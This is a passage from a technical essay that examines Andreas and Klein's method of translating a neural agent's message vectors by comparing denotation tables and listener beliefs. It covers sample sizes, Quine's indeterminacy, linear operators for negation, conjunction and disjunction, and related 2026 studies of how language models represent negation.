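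rep(*e*) = (⟦*e*⟧_W₁, ⟦*e*⟧_W₂, …, ⟦*e*⟧_Wₙ)

rep(*f*) = (⟦*f*⟧_W₁, ⟦*f*⟧_W₂, …, ⟦*f*⟧_Wₙ)

The test is whether rep(*e*) = rep(*f*), which requires a match in all *n* worlds.

The home world should not count towards the match, because a correct description and an accurate decoder agree there whatever the vector means.

Leaving out the home world takes slightly more than leaving out the vector's own scene, because many GenX scenes show the same photograph with different objects circled. For example, scenes 435 to 440 in the scene file that Andreas and Klein (2017) published in *rnn-syn* contain the same eleven objects and differ only in their targets. What a description or a vector picks out does not depend on which objects are circled, so these six scenes count as one world for this test. If a vector comes from scene 435, sampling scene 436 repeats the home world. The paper describes the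 sampled worlds only as "observed elsewhere in the dataset", so it is unclear whether the sampling excluded such repeats. The effect is probably small, since even for scene 435 at most about 2% of the other scenes share its photograph.

If a description and a vector differ on one object in a sampled world, they are not equivalent, because equivalence requires them to pick out the same objects in every possible world. But their tables can match in *n* worlds and differ in the next one, which is why Andreas and Klein call the procedure an "approximate test of equivalence".

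The strict test can also reject a good interpretation. If the decoder treats a vector as "red" for every object except one rare kind, "red" is still a good interpretation, but the tables will differ if that kind of object appears even once. Andreas and Klein therefore also measure agreement on single worlds and single objects.

They call a pair of related descriptions a "certificate". If one vector matches "red" and another matches "not red", the two descriptions together certify that the second vector behaves as the negation of the first. The pair is only as reliable as its two matches, so a single matching description can reasonably be called a certificate too. Both uses are weaker than the mathematical one, because a matching table is only evidence, while a certificate in mathematics is a proof, such as a factorization into two smaller numbers that proves a number is not prime.

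### How many worlds are enough

Suppose that two meanings differ in a fraction *p* of all worlds, and that the sampled worlds are independent draws. The chance that the meanings agree in one world is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they agree in all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring this down to 5 per cent or less, *n* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*):

| Share of worlds in which the meanings differ | Worlds needed |
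|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 |
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

If two meanings differ in a small fraction *p* of worlds, it takes roughly 3/*p* sampled worlds to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a difference. For example, two meanings that differ in 1 per cent of worlds would match in 299 worlds in a row slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. Researchers usually describe 299 matches in a row as excluding a 1 per cent difference at the 95 per cent level. The probability that the two meanings are equivalent also depends on how plausible the match was beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent.

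Most rival descriptions fail much sooner, because every world contains several objects that could separate them. For example, a hypothetical generator might draw ten objects per world evenly from the 63 combinations of colour and shape. "Red" and "red or brown" differ on brown objects, a seventh of the total. About 79 per cent of worlds contain at least one brown object, so two worlds are enough. Two rules that differ only on brown cubes give different results in 15 per cent of worlds, so excluding that difference takes 19 worlds.

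The difficult cases involve rare objects, and GenX has too few worlds to test them. Its 118 photographs cannot provide 299 independent draws. If the photographs are a random sample of the scenes one cares about, a match in all 118 would exclude differences of about 2.5 per cent or more. (Someone who cares only about those 118 photographs could test all of them, with no sampling error.) The paper does not give the number of worlds in a table, so a reader cannot work out how small a difference the published matches exclude.

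This decoder can be tested without sampling, by running it once on each kind of object. Counting types as well as colours and shapes, GenX allows 7 × 9 × 16 = 1,008 combinations, so this takes about a third as many decisions as testing 299 worlds of ten objects. Some combinations, such as a blue, cube-shaped broccoli, may be far from anything in the decoder's training, so a mismatch on them would be weak evidence that the vector and the description differ in meaning. A decoder that sees the whole scene would still require sampling, because there are far too many scenes to list.

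A researcher who tries many descriptions on the same vector also needs more worlds. With 32 colours, shapes and types, there are 1,056 descriptions that use at most one "not", "and" or "or": 32 single attributes, 32 negations, 496 pairs joined by "and" and 496 joined by "or". If every one of them differed from the vector in 1 per cent of worlds, about 52 would still match in all 299. Reducing the expected number of chance matches to 0.05 would take 991 worlds. In practice, most candidates differ from the vector in far more than 1 per cent of worlds, so chance matches are less likely. Andreas and Klein avoided the problem in their first experiment by fixing the description in advance.

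### Attributes that always occur together

If *p* is zero, testing more worlds cannot reveal a difference in meaning. Suppose every lemon in the corpus is a yellow sphere and the corpus contains no other yellow spheres. "The lemon" and "the yellow sphere" then pick out the same objects in every world, so the chance of a match is 1 for any *n*. Philosophers call such terms coextensive. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which perhaps apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning.

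The corpus is varied enough to separate some pairs of this kind. For one GenX scene, some workers wrote "the red and yellow toys" and another wrote "the red objects and the lemon". These phrases pick out the same objects wherever lemons are the only yellow objects, but a different scene has a yellow rectangle, which only the first phrase covers.

For pairs that the corpus cannot separate, a tester can invent a case that would, as Carnap did with the unicorn. The decoder takes an object as a list of features, so it can accept or reject a purple lemon even if none exists in the corpus. But if no purple lemon appeared in training, then training did not require the encoder and decoder to distinguish "lemon" from "yellow sphere", and the decoder's output may reflect only how it extrapolates.

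A tester who makes up objects must also decide which combinations of properties to allow. In a game where every object is exactly one of red, blue or green, "red" and "neither blue nor green" are equivalent. But if the tester makes up an object with no colour, the formula for "neither blue nor green" is true of it and the formula for "red" is false. The two descriptions are therefore equivalent only if colourless objects are excluded.

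Quine raised a similar problem for Carnap, who wanted to explain which statements are true because of their meanings alone. Carnap said they are the statements that are true under every "state-description", an assignment of true or false to each of the simplest statements in a language. Quine objected that this works only if the simplest statements are independent of each other. "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" are not, yet one assignment makes both true. Excluding that assignment requires knowing what "bachelor" means, which is the sort of thing the account was supposed to explain.

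In the reference game, we can assume that every object has one colour because the corpus is built that way. The assumption is harmless, but it shows that matching tables establish equivalence only within a chosen set of worlds, so they do not define sameness of meaning in general.

Quine later argued for the more radical indeterminacy of translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains it with his best-known example. A translator who knows nothing of the local language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Later she points at things, asks "Gavagai?", and records whether the speaker assents or dissents. If the same situations prompt him to assent to "gavagai" and her to assent to "rabbit", the two sentences have what Quine called the same stimulus meaning.

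Comparing rep(*e*) with rep(*f*) is very close to what Quine's translator does, with the decoder's decisions in place of the speaker's answers. But the translator's evidence fits "undetached rabbit-part" as well as it fits "rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of the two the speaker means.

In *Determinacy of Translation*, the philosopher Colin McGinn rejects this step. He argues that physicists' evidence can also fit more than one theory, yet nobody concludes that physical reality is indeterminate. He adds that we can reasonably assume some uniformity in nature, which rules out the strange translations. Other humans are no more likely to mean "undetached rabbit part" than newly observed electrons are to have a positive charge. McGinn notes that Chomsky, among others, has taken the same position.

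This reply works well for people but is less help with networks, because a translator can assume that a speaker is much like her, but not that an encoder is. The networks described earlier, which scored 95 per cent on random noise, had developed a code that no translator would have guessed from how people use words.

On a more modest reading, given in *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), Quine thought that a claim about what someone's words refer to is only a claim that we can map those words onto our own in a way that fits all the observable behaviour. On this view, saying that a vector means "red" is only saying that "red" correctly predicts what the decoder will accept, and any other wording with the same predictions is just as correct. This reading fits the method well, since the tables test only predictions.

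The rabbit-part problem has no practical effect in the reference game, where the world is already divided into objects and the decoder only accepts or rejects each one. The distinction between "the lemon" and "the yellow sphere" does matter, because the two descriptions lead to different decisions once someone adds a yellow ball.

### Three theories of what the decoder will accept

Andreas and Klein first used the tables to measure how often the encoder's messages mean the same as people's descriptions of the same scenes. For each scene in the GenX test set, they computed rep(*f*) and compared it with the predictions of three theories. The random theory accepts or rejects every object with equal probability. The literal theory accepts an object only if it exactly matches one of the original targets. The human theory applies the most frequent human formula for the scene.

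Suppose the targets in the home world are a red circle and a red triangle, and most people call them "red". In a new world, the literal and human theories predict:

| Object in the new world | Literal theory | Human theory |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | accept | accept |
| red square | **reject** | **accept** |
| blue circle | reject | reject |
| green triangle | reject | reject |

The literal theory would be right if the vector were just a list of the targets. The results were:

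| Agreement on | Random theory | Literal theory | Human theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Whole worlds | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Whole tables | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The human theory is wrong about 8 per cent of objects, compared with 26 per cent for the literal theory. The difference has to come from objects on which the two theories disagree, like the red square. The decoder often accepts objects that were not among the targets but fit the human description, so most of these vectors generalize to new objects rather than simply listing the targets. Human descriptions predict fairly well how they generalize.

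### Reading the three scores

Object agreement makes the match look closer than it is. Suppose the tables cover three worlds of four objects each, and the vector and the description disagree about one of the twelve objects. Object agreement is then 11 out of 12, or 0.92, and world agreement is 2 out of 3, but the tables do not match. Andreas and Klein give only the object figures in their talk slides.

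The paper reports that about a third of the messages had tables that exactly matched those of the human descriptions, and calls this "strong evidence that they carry the same semantics". That is fair for those messages if the tables contain enough worlds, but the other two thirds or so did not match exactly.

Many of the messages that failed the strict test were near misses. If all the tables are the same size, the 35 per cent of messages that match completely contribute 0.35 to each average, so the other 65 per cent must agree on about 88 per cent of objects and 43 per cent of worlds on average.

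The errors also cluster in certain worlds. If they fell independently on 8 per cent of objects, a world of ten objects, about the average in GenX, would match 0.92¹⁰ = 43 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 63 per cent, with about two errors in each world that fails. Some of this is because a third of the messages have no errors. But errors cluster in the other messages too, where the same calculation predicts that 27 per cent of worlds will match and 43 per cent do.

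We would expect clustering if the vector and the description are both consistent rules that differ on some kind of object. If people say "orange" and the vector behaves like "orange and arch", every orange cube produces an error, and a world without orange cubes may produce none. Other explanations are possible, such as the decoder handling a few messages very badly. Listing the kinds of object behind the errors would help to distinguish these explanations.

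Table agreement is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the tables, because adding a world can break a match but never create one. If each world matched independently with probability 0.63, table agreement would be about 0.25 for three-world tables, and 0.35 would not be much higher. For ten-world tables it would be about 0.01, and 0.35 would mean that some messages follow the human description very consistently.

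The test set is also small. FitzGerald and colleagues held out 43 scenes, so if each was used once, 0.35 corresponds to 15 scenes and 0.05 to two. Treating the 43 as a random sample gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 22 to 50 per cent for the human theory. The gap between the human and literal theories is too large to be due to chance, but the claim that "a third" of messages match is only approximate.

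### Theories that the experiment left out

The random and literal theories are weak baselines. Even a theory that rejects every object could score above 0.50, because many descriptions pick out only a few objects. One GenX scene has a single yellow rectangle among seven objects, and rejecting all seven would be right about six. The literal theory also rejects most objects, which may account for some of its 0.74 score.

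A stronger competing theory would be that the decoder accepts a new object if it has more in common with the original targets than with the objects that were not targets. This is a natural guess because neural networks often treat similar inputs alike, and it involves no descriptions. Unlike the literal theory, it could predict that the decoder accepts a red square when the original targets were a red circle and a red triangle. If this theory also scored about 0.92, the result would be much weaker evidence that the messages resemble human descriptions.

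Another possibility is that the vector follows the shortest formula that fits the scene. A function in logic.py searches a list of formulas for such a formula, but it calls a helper that the file does not define, and Andreas and Klein report no results for this theory. In the scene with a single orange arch, the most frequent human formula was "orange and arch", although "orange" alone was enough, so the two theories make different predictions about orange cubes. If the shortest formula predicted the decoder as well as the human formula did, the agreement might only reflect a preference for simple rules that people and networks share.

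It would also help to compare the 35 per cent with a human benchmark. This could be the share of speakers whose descriptions had the most frequent formula, averaged over the test scenes. The share varies a lot between scenes, from about a third in one of those described earlier to all 20 speakers in a scene with a red cube. If the average were 40 per cent, the encoder would match the most common description nearly as often as a typical person does, whereas if it were 90 per cent, the encoder would do so far less often.

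## Finding negation, conjunction and disjunction among certified vectors

Davidson's demand about structure is relevant here because a match between one vector and one description does not show whether the encoder's code has any structure. The code could be like a codebook in which the entries for "red" and "not red" are unrelated. Andreas and Klein therefore looked for a single operation that turns the vector for any description into the vector for its negation, and for similar operations corresponding to "and" and "or".

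### The paired certificate

In a paired certificate for negation, a description *e* matches the vector *f*, and its negation *e*′ matches another vector, *f*′:

*e*′ = ¬*e*,  rep(*e*) = rep(*f*),  rep(*e*′) = rep(*f*′)

In every sampled world, the decoder then accepts an object given *f*′ exactly when it rejects that object given *f*, so *f*′ behaves as the negation of *f*.

The two vectors can come from separate scenes. In one GenX scene, the targets are four red objects, which most people called red objects or toys. In another, the targets are everything except two red objects, and people wrote descriptions like "every thing that is not red". The encoder reads each scene separately, so a regular relationship between the two vectors would be a property of its code.

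People also wrote "all the objects except the red ones". Andreas and Klein's code simplifies this to "not red" too, so both wordings can supply a negation.

For conjunction and disjunction, each example has three descriptions and three vectors, and the third description combines the first two with a logical "and" or "or". English wording is misleading here, since "the blue and red items" is a disjunction and "green squares" is a conjunction.

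### Estimating the operators

Andreas and Klein assumed that negation is linear, meaning that one fixed matrix *N* can turn *f* into *f*′ by multiplication. They called this a strong assumption, but earlier work had captured many kinds of relation with linear maps. They chose the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the training pairs:

*N̂* = argmin_N Σ ‖*Nf* − *f*′‖²

If the inputs are varied enough, the solution is *N̂* = (Σ *f*′*f*ᵀ)(Σ *ff*ᵀ)⁻¹.

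To see how this works, suppose that a message has two numbers and that every object is red or blue, and a square or a circle. The decoder adds the first number if the object is red and subtracts it if not. It adds the second number if the object is a square and subtracts it if not. It accepts the object if the total is above zero. The certified pairs are:

| Description | Its vector *f* | Negation | Its vector *f*′ |
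|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (2, 0) | "not red" | (−2, 1) |
| "red" | (2, 0) | "not red" | (−2, −1) |
| "square" | (0, 2) | "not square" | (1, −2) |
| "square" | (0, 2) | "not square" | (−1, −2) |

The vector for "red" appears twice because two vectors from other scenes match "not red". Least squares averages those two matches, so *N* sends (2, 0) to (−2, 0). It likewise sends (0, 2) to (0, −2). In the formula, the first sum is a matrix with −8 in both diagonal entries and the second has 8 in both, so *N* reverses the sign of each coordinate.

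This *N* misses each of the four partners by a distance of 1. But (−2, 0) still makes the decoder accept the blue objects and reject the red ones, so its denotation table is correct. *N* also works on a new vector for "red", turning (3, 1) into (−3, −1).

For conjunction and disjunction, Andreas and Klein estimated a matrix *M* from the groups of three:

*M̂* = argmin_M Σ ‖*Mf* + *Mf*′ − *f*″‖²

The same matrix multiplies both inputs because "red or blue" means the same as "blue or red". Since *Mf* + *Mf*′ = *M*(*f* + *f*′), the operator's output depends only on the sum of the two vectors.

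### What the decoder does with the new vectors

To test negation, Andreas and Klein took vectors from the test set that already matched a known formula *e*, multiplied them by *N*, and ran the decoder on the results. They then compared rep(*Nf*) with the table for ¬*e*. They tested the other operators in the same way:

| Operation | Theory | Objects | Worlds | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
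| | Literal | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| | Logical | **0.97** | **0.81** | **0.45** |
| Disjunction | Random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Literal | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Logical | **0.92** | **0.54** | **0.19** |
| Conjunction | Random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Literal | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| | Logical | **0.90** | **0.56** | **0.37** |

Negation works best. If the decoder agrees with "not red" on 97 per cent of objects, it agrees with "red" on only 3 per cent, so multiplying the vector by *N* reverses nearly every decision.

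The 0.97 is higher than the 0.92 that human descriptions scored on the encoder's unaltered messages, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the negation test uses only vectors that match a formula perfectly. Their agreement is therefore 1.00 before *N* is applied. *N* then introduces errors on 3 per cent of objects, which leaves at least one error in 55 per cent of the tables.

Disjunction and conjunction have similar object scores but different baselines. The literal theory, which rejects most objects, scores 0.81 on conjunctions because phrases such as "green and square" pick out few objects. The conjunction operator improves on its baseline by only 9 percentage points, compared with 34 for the disjunction operator.

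Conjunction nevertheless produces almost twice as many perfect tables. If all the tables are the same size, the decoder agrees with the formula on about 84 per cent of objects in the 63 per cent of conjunction cases that are not perfect, and on 90 per cent in the imperfect disjunction cases. So when the conjunction operator fails, it tends to make more mistakes than the disjunction operator does. Andreas and Klein concluded that both operations have some counterpart in the code, but that linear maps do not approximate them well everywhere.

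Andreas and Klein also plotted some of the vectors along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the vectors vary most. The negation plot in their slides pairs "every thing that is red" with "all the toys that are not red", and "only the blue and green objects" with "all items that are not blue or green". The predicted vectors lie close to the true ones, and negation looks roughly like reflection through a central point. The disjunction plot has clusters for red, blue and yellow objects and for the three combinations of two colours.

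The reflection is simple and convincing, but the plot may make it look tidier than it is. The centres of four clusters can differ in three independent directions, and a flat plot can show only two. The plot may therefore hide a difference between the midpoints of the two pairs if that difference is smaller than the distance between opposites. The game could also encourage a reflection. If training was equally likely to choose a set of targets or its complement, swapping targets and non-targets would leave the task unchanged, and a code that reverses signs would suit it well.

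### How many pairs the matrix rests on

*N* has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Each pair supplies 64 equations, so determining all the entries requires 64 pairs with linearly independent input vectors. Ten pairs that match the same "red" vector with different "not red" vectors supply only one input vector.

The paper does not give the number of training pairs, but the corpus size suggests a limit. GenX has 226 scenes outside the held-out set. If each scene supplies one vector and 35 per cent of the vectors match a description, as in the test set, about 79 are certified. Only those whose descriptions have a certified negation can be used in the estimate. The number of independent inputs could therefore easily be below 64, in which case many different matrices would fit the training pairs equally well.

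The test cases are probably not independent either. The literal theory's score of 0.03 for negation in the table implies at least 29 cases, because one success in 28 would round to 0.04. The scores of 0.01 for the other operations imply at least 67 cases each. But 43 test scenes at a match rate of 35 per cent provide only about 15 certified vectors, so the same vectors probably appear in several cases.

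This matters because a large matrix can memorize. In the two-number example, "red" and "square" have independent vectors, so some matrix sends them exactly to any two vectors we choose, even "red" to "not square" and "square" to "not red". When each vector has 64 numbers, a matrix can do the same for up to 64 independent vectors, even if their positions are random. If the vectors for each description also form a tight cluster, the matrix will work on new vectors for the same descriptions.

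Andreas and Klein argued that if the network had no notion of negation, there would be no predictable relationship between *f* and *f*′. This argument holds for descriptions that were not used to estimate the matrix. For descriptions in both the training and test sets, the matrix might have learned a list of opposites, and the paper does not report how much the two sets overlap.

Two controls would settle this. The first removes every pair that involves one colour, such as green, estimates the matrix *N* from the rest, and checks whether *N* turns "green" into "not green". The second pairs each description with the negation of a different one and re-estimates *N*. If the mismatched version predicts its own test pairs equally well, 0.97 is no evidence that the code represents negation as one operation.

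### Which messages the operators apply to

Both the estimate and the test use only certified vectors, which are the messages that most resemble human language. About two thirds of the messages on the test scenes failed the strict test, and the results do not show what *N* does to them. The selection also favours short, common descriptions, because a phrase and its negation must both appear in the corpus.

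However, testing an operator does not require English. For any message *f*, we can run the decoder on *f* and *Nf* and count how often the decisions are opposite. Likewise, *M* for conjunction should produce a vector for which the decoder accepts an object only if it accepts that object for both *f* and *f*′. These tests work even on messages that nobody could describe. If *N* reversed 97 per cent of decisions on those messages too, negation would be regular across the whole code, but if it reversed only 60 per cent, negation would be regular only where the code already resembles language.

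Even then, the result would show how the decoder responds, not that the encoder uses *N*. Given a scene in which everything except the red objects is a target, the encoder can produce the vector for "not red" without first computing one for "red". Andreas and Klein estimated *N* after training, and neither network contains it as a separate step. To show that the encoder computes "not red" from "red", one would have to find an intermediate state that represents "red", change it to "blue", and see whether the final message changes to "not blue".

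### Why exact versions of "and" and "or" would coincide

The form of *M* has a surprising consequence. Suppose that *M* worked exactly for conjunction, so that *Mf* + *Mf*′ was always the very vector that stands for the combined description. Now combine a description with itself. "Red and red" means "red", so the result has to be the original vector:

*Mf* + *Mf* = *f*,  and therefore  *Mf* = ½*f*

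If this holds for 64 linearly independent vectors, *M* must be half the identity matrix. The same argument applies to disjunction, because "red or red" also means "red". Both operators would then return the midpoint (*f* + *f*′)/2, and "red and square" would have the same vector as "red or square".

In practice, the estimate avoids this because nobody describes toys as "red and red", so no such example moves *M* towards half the identity. Andreas and Klein's code also skips combinations of an expression with itself when it lists candidate formulas.

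The test is also easier to pass, because it only requires the new vector to have the right denotation table, and many different vectors can share a table. Extending the two-number example to four numbers shows how this helps. The decoder adds the third number to every total and ignores the fourth, which is always 1. "Red" is now (1, 0, 0, 1), and "square" is (0, 1, 0, 1).

The "and" operator adds the two messages, keeps the first two numbers of the sum, replaces the third with minus half of the fourth, and halves the fourth. The "or" operator does the same but uses plus half of the fourth. Both are linear, and they give these totals:

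| Description | Vector | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0, 0, 1) | **1** | **1** | −1 | −1 |
| "red and red" | (2, 0, −1, 1) | **1** | **1** | −3 | −3 |
| "red or red" | (2, 0, 1, 1) | **3** | **3** | −1 | −1 |
| "red and square" | (1, 1, −1, 1) | **1** | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| "red or square" | (1, 1, 1, 1) | **3** | **1** | **1** | −1 |

The first three vectors differ, but the decoder accepts the same objects with each. The two operators can therefore handle "red and red" and "red or red" correctly and still give different results for "red" and "square".

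### Applying the operators more than once

Andreas and Klein left open what happens when several transformations follow one another, as in "not (red or blue)". Double negation is the easiest case to check. "Not not red" means "red", so rep(*NNf*) should equal rep(*f*). If *N* also shrinks vectors by 10 per cent each time, ten applications will leave 35 per cent of the original length, and the decoder may stop responding correctly long before the tenth.

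GenX speakers also wrote longer lists, such as "the red, yellow and orange toys", which an operator on two inputs has to build in stages. If *M* is close to half the identity, "red or (yellow or orange)" gives red a weight of one half and the others a quarter each, while "(red or yellow) or orange" gives orange the weight of one half. The two descriptions mean the same thing, but their vectors could lead the decoder to different decisions.

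Combining negation with conjunction gives a stricter result. "Not (not red and not square)" means "red or square". Suppose that negation is exactly a change of sign, so that *Nf* = −*f*, and that *M* is the operator for "and". The vector for the longer description is then

−*M*(−*f* − *f*′) = *M*(*f* + *f*′)

which is also the vector for "red and square". The decoder cannot accept different objects for the same vector, so matching tables instead of vectors does not help. If *N* only changes signs, either *M* fails on some negated descriptions or *N* fails on some of the vectors that *M* produces.

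The four-number code avoids this contradiction if negation reverses the first three numbers and leaves the fourth unchanged. A real code could contain a similar constant component. The published plot cannot show whether it does, because principal components measure variation around the average vector, so the plot's centre need not be the origin.

The four-number code still fails on some nested descriptions. Take "(red and not square) or (square and not red)", which should pick out the red circle and the blue square. The vectors for its two halves are (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), and their sum is (0, 0, −2, 2). The vectors for the two halves of "(red and square) or (neither red nor square)" have the same sum, even though this description picks out the other two objects. Any operator that receives only the sum must therefore give both descriptions the same vector. With 64 numbers and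 a more flexible decoder, the sums need not be equal, but operators that work on single operations may still fail on nested ones.

### Negation as a direction in language models

Recent studies of language models often describe negation as a direction, meaning that the vector for a negated phrase is roughly the original vector *f* plus a fixed vector *d*. This differs from reflection because adding *d* twice gives *f* + 2*d* instead of returning to *f*. Under a reflection, the step from "red" to "not red" also points the opposite way from the step from "not red" to "red", so adding one fixed vector cannot produce both.

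Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contain "not". At one middle layer of Gemma 3-12B, the changes that "not" made to the internal vector at the end of the question had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean. Subtracting the mean change from the vectors for negated questions restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases, so the direction affects the answer.

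The experimenters still have to know when to add the direction and when to subtract it. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) computes directions from pairs of sentences in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese, then uses a positive multiple to add negation and a negative multiple to remove it. Andreas and Klein's *N* is meant to do both with one operation.

The direction also does not contain the answer. Yoon and colleagues found that later parts of the model weaken retrieval of "Madrid", strengthen the general category of cities, and promote a favoured alternative such as "Paris". This differs from taking a complement, because the favoured alternative does not reliably depend on which answer the question excludes. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, more often when that answer was also their favourite.

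Like Andreas and Klein, Yoon and colleagues estimated their direction only from cases that worked. But they also examined the failures and found the same mechanism in a weaker form. One attention head's attention to the words that identify the original answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent in successful cases, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent in failures.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They used 162 questions in four formats, with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly at the end of the negated phrase by about the fourth layer. They argue that adding a "not" vector cannot be the whole explanation, because "not" by itself does not make any particular answer more likely. Around layer 14, the model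 appeared to build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promoted "solid".

They found signs of such a representation in over 80 per cent of examples, and of the model suppressing the original concept in over 30 per cent. The criterion was lenient, since an example counted if another language model judged at least one of the ten most promoted words relevant in at least one of nine layers. But both percentages come from the same kind of test, so the comparison supports their view that construction plays a larger role than suppression. The disagreement with Yoon and colleagues may partly reflect the prompts, since "not an amphibian" names the excluded category, while "not the capital of Spain" requires the model to retrieve the excluded answer first.

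A vector can also contain information about negation that the rest of the system does not use. The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested preferred the correct answer on only 45 to 58 per cent of negated prompts, although "not" moved their preferences in the right direction more than 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers disabled attention in the later layers, Llama's accuracy rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent.

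*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that match pictures with captions by comparing their vectors. The differences between "not X" and "X" had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.62. Yoon and colleagues' 0.853 is similarity to the mean, and 0.62 corresponds to about 0.79 on that measure if the differences are of equal length. But the differences were only 31 per cent as long as the caption vectors. Two vectors of equal length that differ by that much have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so "not a dog" remains very close to "a dog". The paper concludes that the vectors encode negation and that the system fails because of how it compares them. In the reference game, by contrast, training forces the decoder to treat "red" and "not red" as opposites.

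### Other logical operators

Conjunction and disjunction are harder to capture with one matrix, so some recent work changes the representation instead. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents a concept as a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces, "or" is the smallest subspace containing both, and "not" is the set of all directions at right angles to the original. Combining a subspace with itself under either operation gives the same subspace, so "and" and "or" stay distinct without needing approximate matches.

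A drawback of this method is that expressions that are equivalent in ordinary logic can have different results. Take three different lines through the origin, *A*, *B* and *C*, in one plane. "*B* or *C*" is the whole plane, so "*A* and (*B* or *C*)" is *A*, but "(*A* and *B*) or (*A* and *C*)" contains only the origin. The method also builds these operations into the representation, whereas Andreas and Klein looked for operations that had developed without anyone designing them.

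*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that such operations develop in language models. It uses formal concept analysis, which defines a concept by a set of attributes and all the objects that have them. The attributes are much like a description, and the objects like its denotation. The paper treats attributes as directions in the model's vector space and derives intersection and union from the sets of objects that share those attributes. It reports supporting evidence from WordNet, a database of word meanings arranged in hierarchies.

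A theoretical result helps explain why negation might be easier than the other operations. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers predicates whose truth values, 1 or 0, are exact weighted sums of an object's features. If the features include a constant 1, then "not red" is also an exact weighted sum, because its value is 1 minus the value for "red". "Red and square" may not be. Over a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, "red" has the values 1, 1, 0, 0, "square" has 1, 0, 1, 0, and "red and square" has 1, 0, 0, 0. No weighted sum of "red", "square" and a constant gives these last values. The constant's weight must be 0 to give 0 for the blue circle, and the other two weights must then be 0 to give 0 for the red circle and the blue square, so the red square would also get 0 instead of 1.

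Andreas and Klein's decoder is less restricted, since it has several layers and only has to put each object on the right side of a threshold. The four-number example used a threshold to represent "red and square". Still, their results follow the same pattern, with a linear operator fitting negation better than it fits conjunction or disjunction.

The same paper shows that exact readouts allow any logical combination of individual statements, because a system can first compute the truth values and then combine them. In the reference game, one can likewise run the decoder once with *f* and once with *f*′, then keep only the objects it accepts both times.

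## Matching messages by the beliefs they give a listener

Comparing sets works for a message like "red", because an object either is red or isn't. Many messages are less definite. In the driving game from *Translating Neuralese*, people typed things like "you first" and "proceed" to a driver they could not see. Such a message makes some positions of the other car more likely and others less likely, but may rule out none. Andreas and colleagues therefore compared probabilities instead of sets. Their method is the older of the two. *Learning from Language* (Andreas, 2018), a doctoral thesis that covers the same material, refers to the paper with the denotation tables as later work.

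### From a message to a belief

Let *x* be the speaker's situation, *c* the context (what the listener can observe), and *m* a message, which can be a vector or a phrase. The listener starts with some idea of which situations are common and updates it by Bayes' rule:

β(*m*, *c*) = p(*x* | *m*, *c*) = p(*m* | *x*) p(*x*, *c*) / Σ_x′ p(*m* | *x*′) p(*x*′, *c*)

Here p(*m* | *x*) is how often the speaker sends *m* in situation *x*, and p(*x*, *c*) is how often the situation and the context occur together. The result, β, is the listener belief, which gives a probability for each situation the speaker might be in.

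Take an invented case in which the speaker's car is equally likely to be approaching the intersection, inside it or past it. An agent sends the vector *f* mostly from inside. People sometimes say "crossing" from inside, and they often say "going" wherever they are:

| Speaker's car | Sends *f* | Says "crossing" | Says "going" | Belief after *f* | Belief after "crossing" | Belief after "going" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
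| approaching | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| inside | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | **0.80** | **0.75** | 0.33 |
| past | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.33 |

"Crossing" gives a listener almost the same belief as *f*, although people say it much less often than the agent sends *f*. Only the ratios within a column matter, because Bayes' rule divides out any constant factor.

If a speaker sends a message with the same probability in every situation in some set and never outside it, the listener's belief after hearing it is the prior restricted to that set. Two such messages give the same beliefs only if their sets match, so exact table matching is close to a special case of matching by beliefs.

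A denotation table uses a formula that gives the objects a phrase is true of, whereas a belief uses the situations in which people choose the phrase. In the GenX scene with a single orange arch, people's phrases amounted to three different formulas. The table method keeps only the most frequent one, while a belief can reflect all three in proportion to how often people used them. The belief method also avoids parsing errors because it needs no formulas.

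### Scoring a translation

Andreas and colleagues measure the difference between two beliefs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ_x β(*x*) ln [β(*x*) / β′(*x*)]

The KL divergence between the two beliefs is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. It is 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.125) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.75) = 0.007 for "crossing" and 0.46 for "going", so "crossing" is the better translation.

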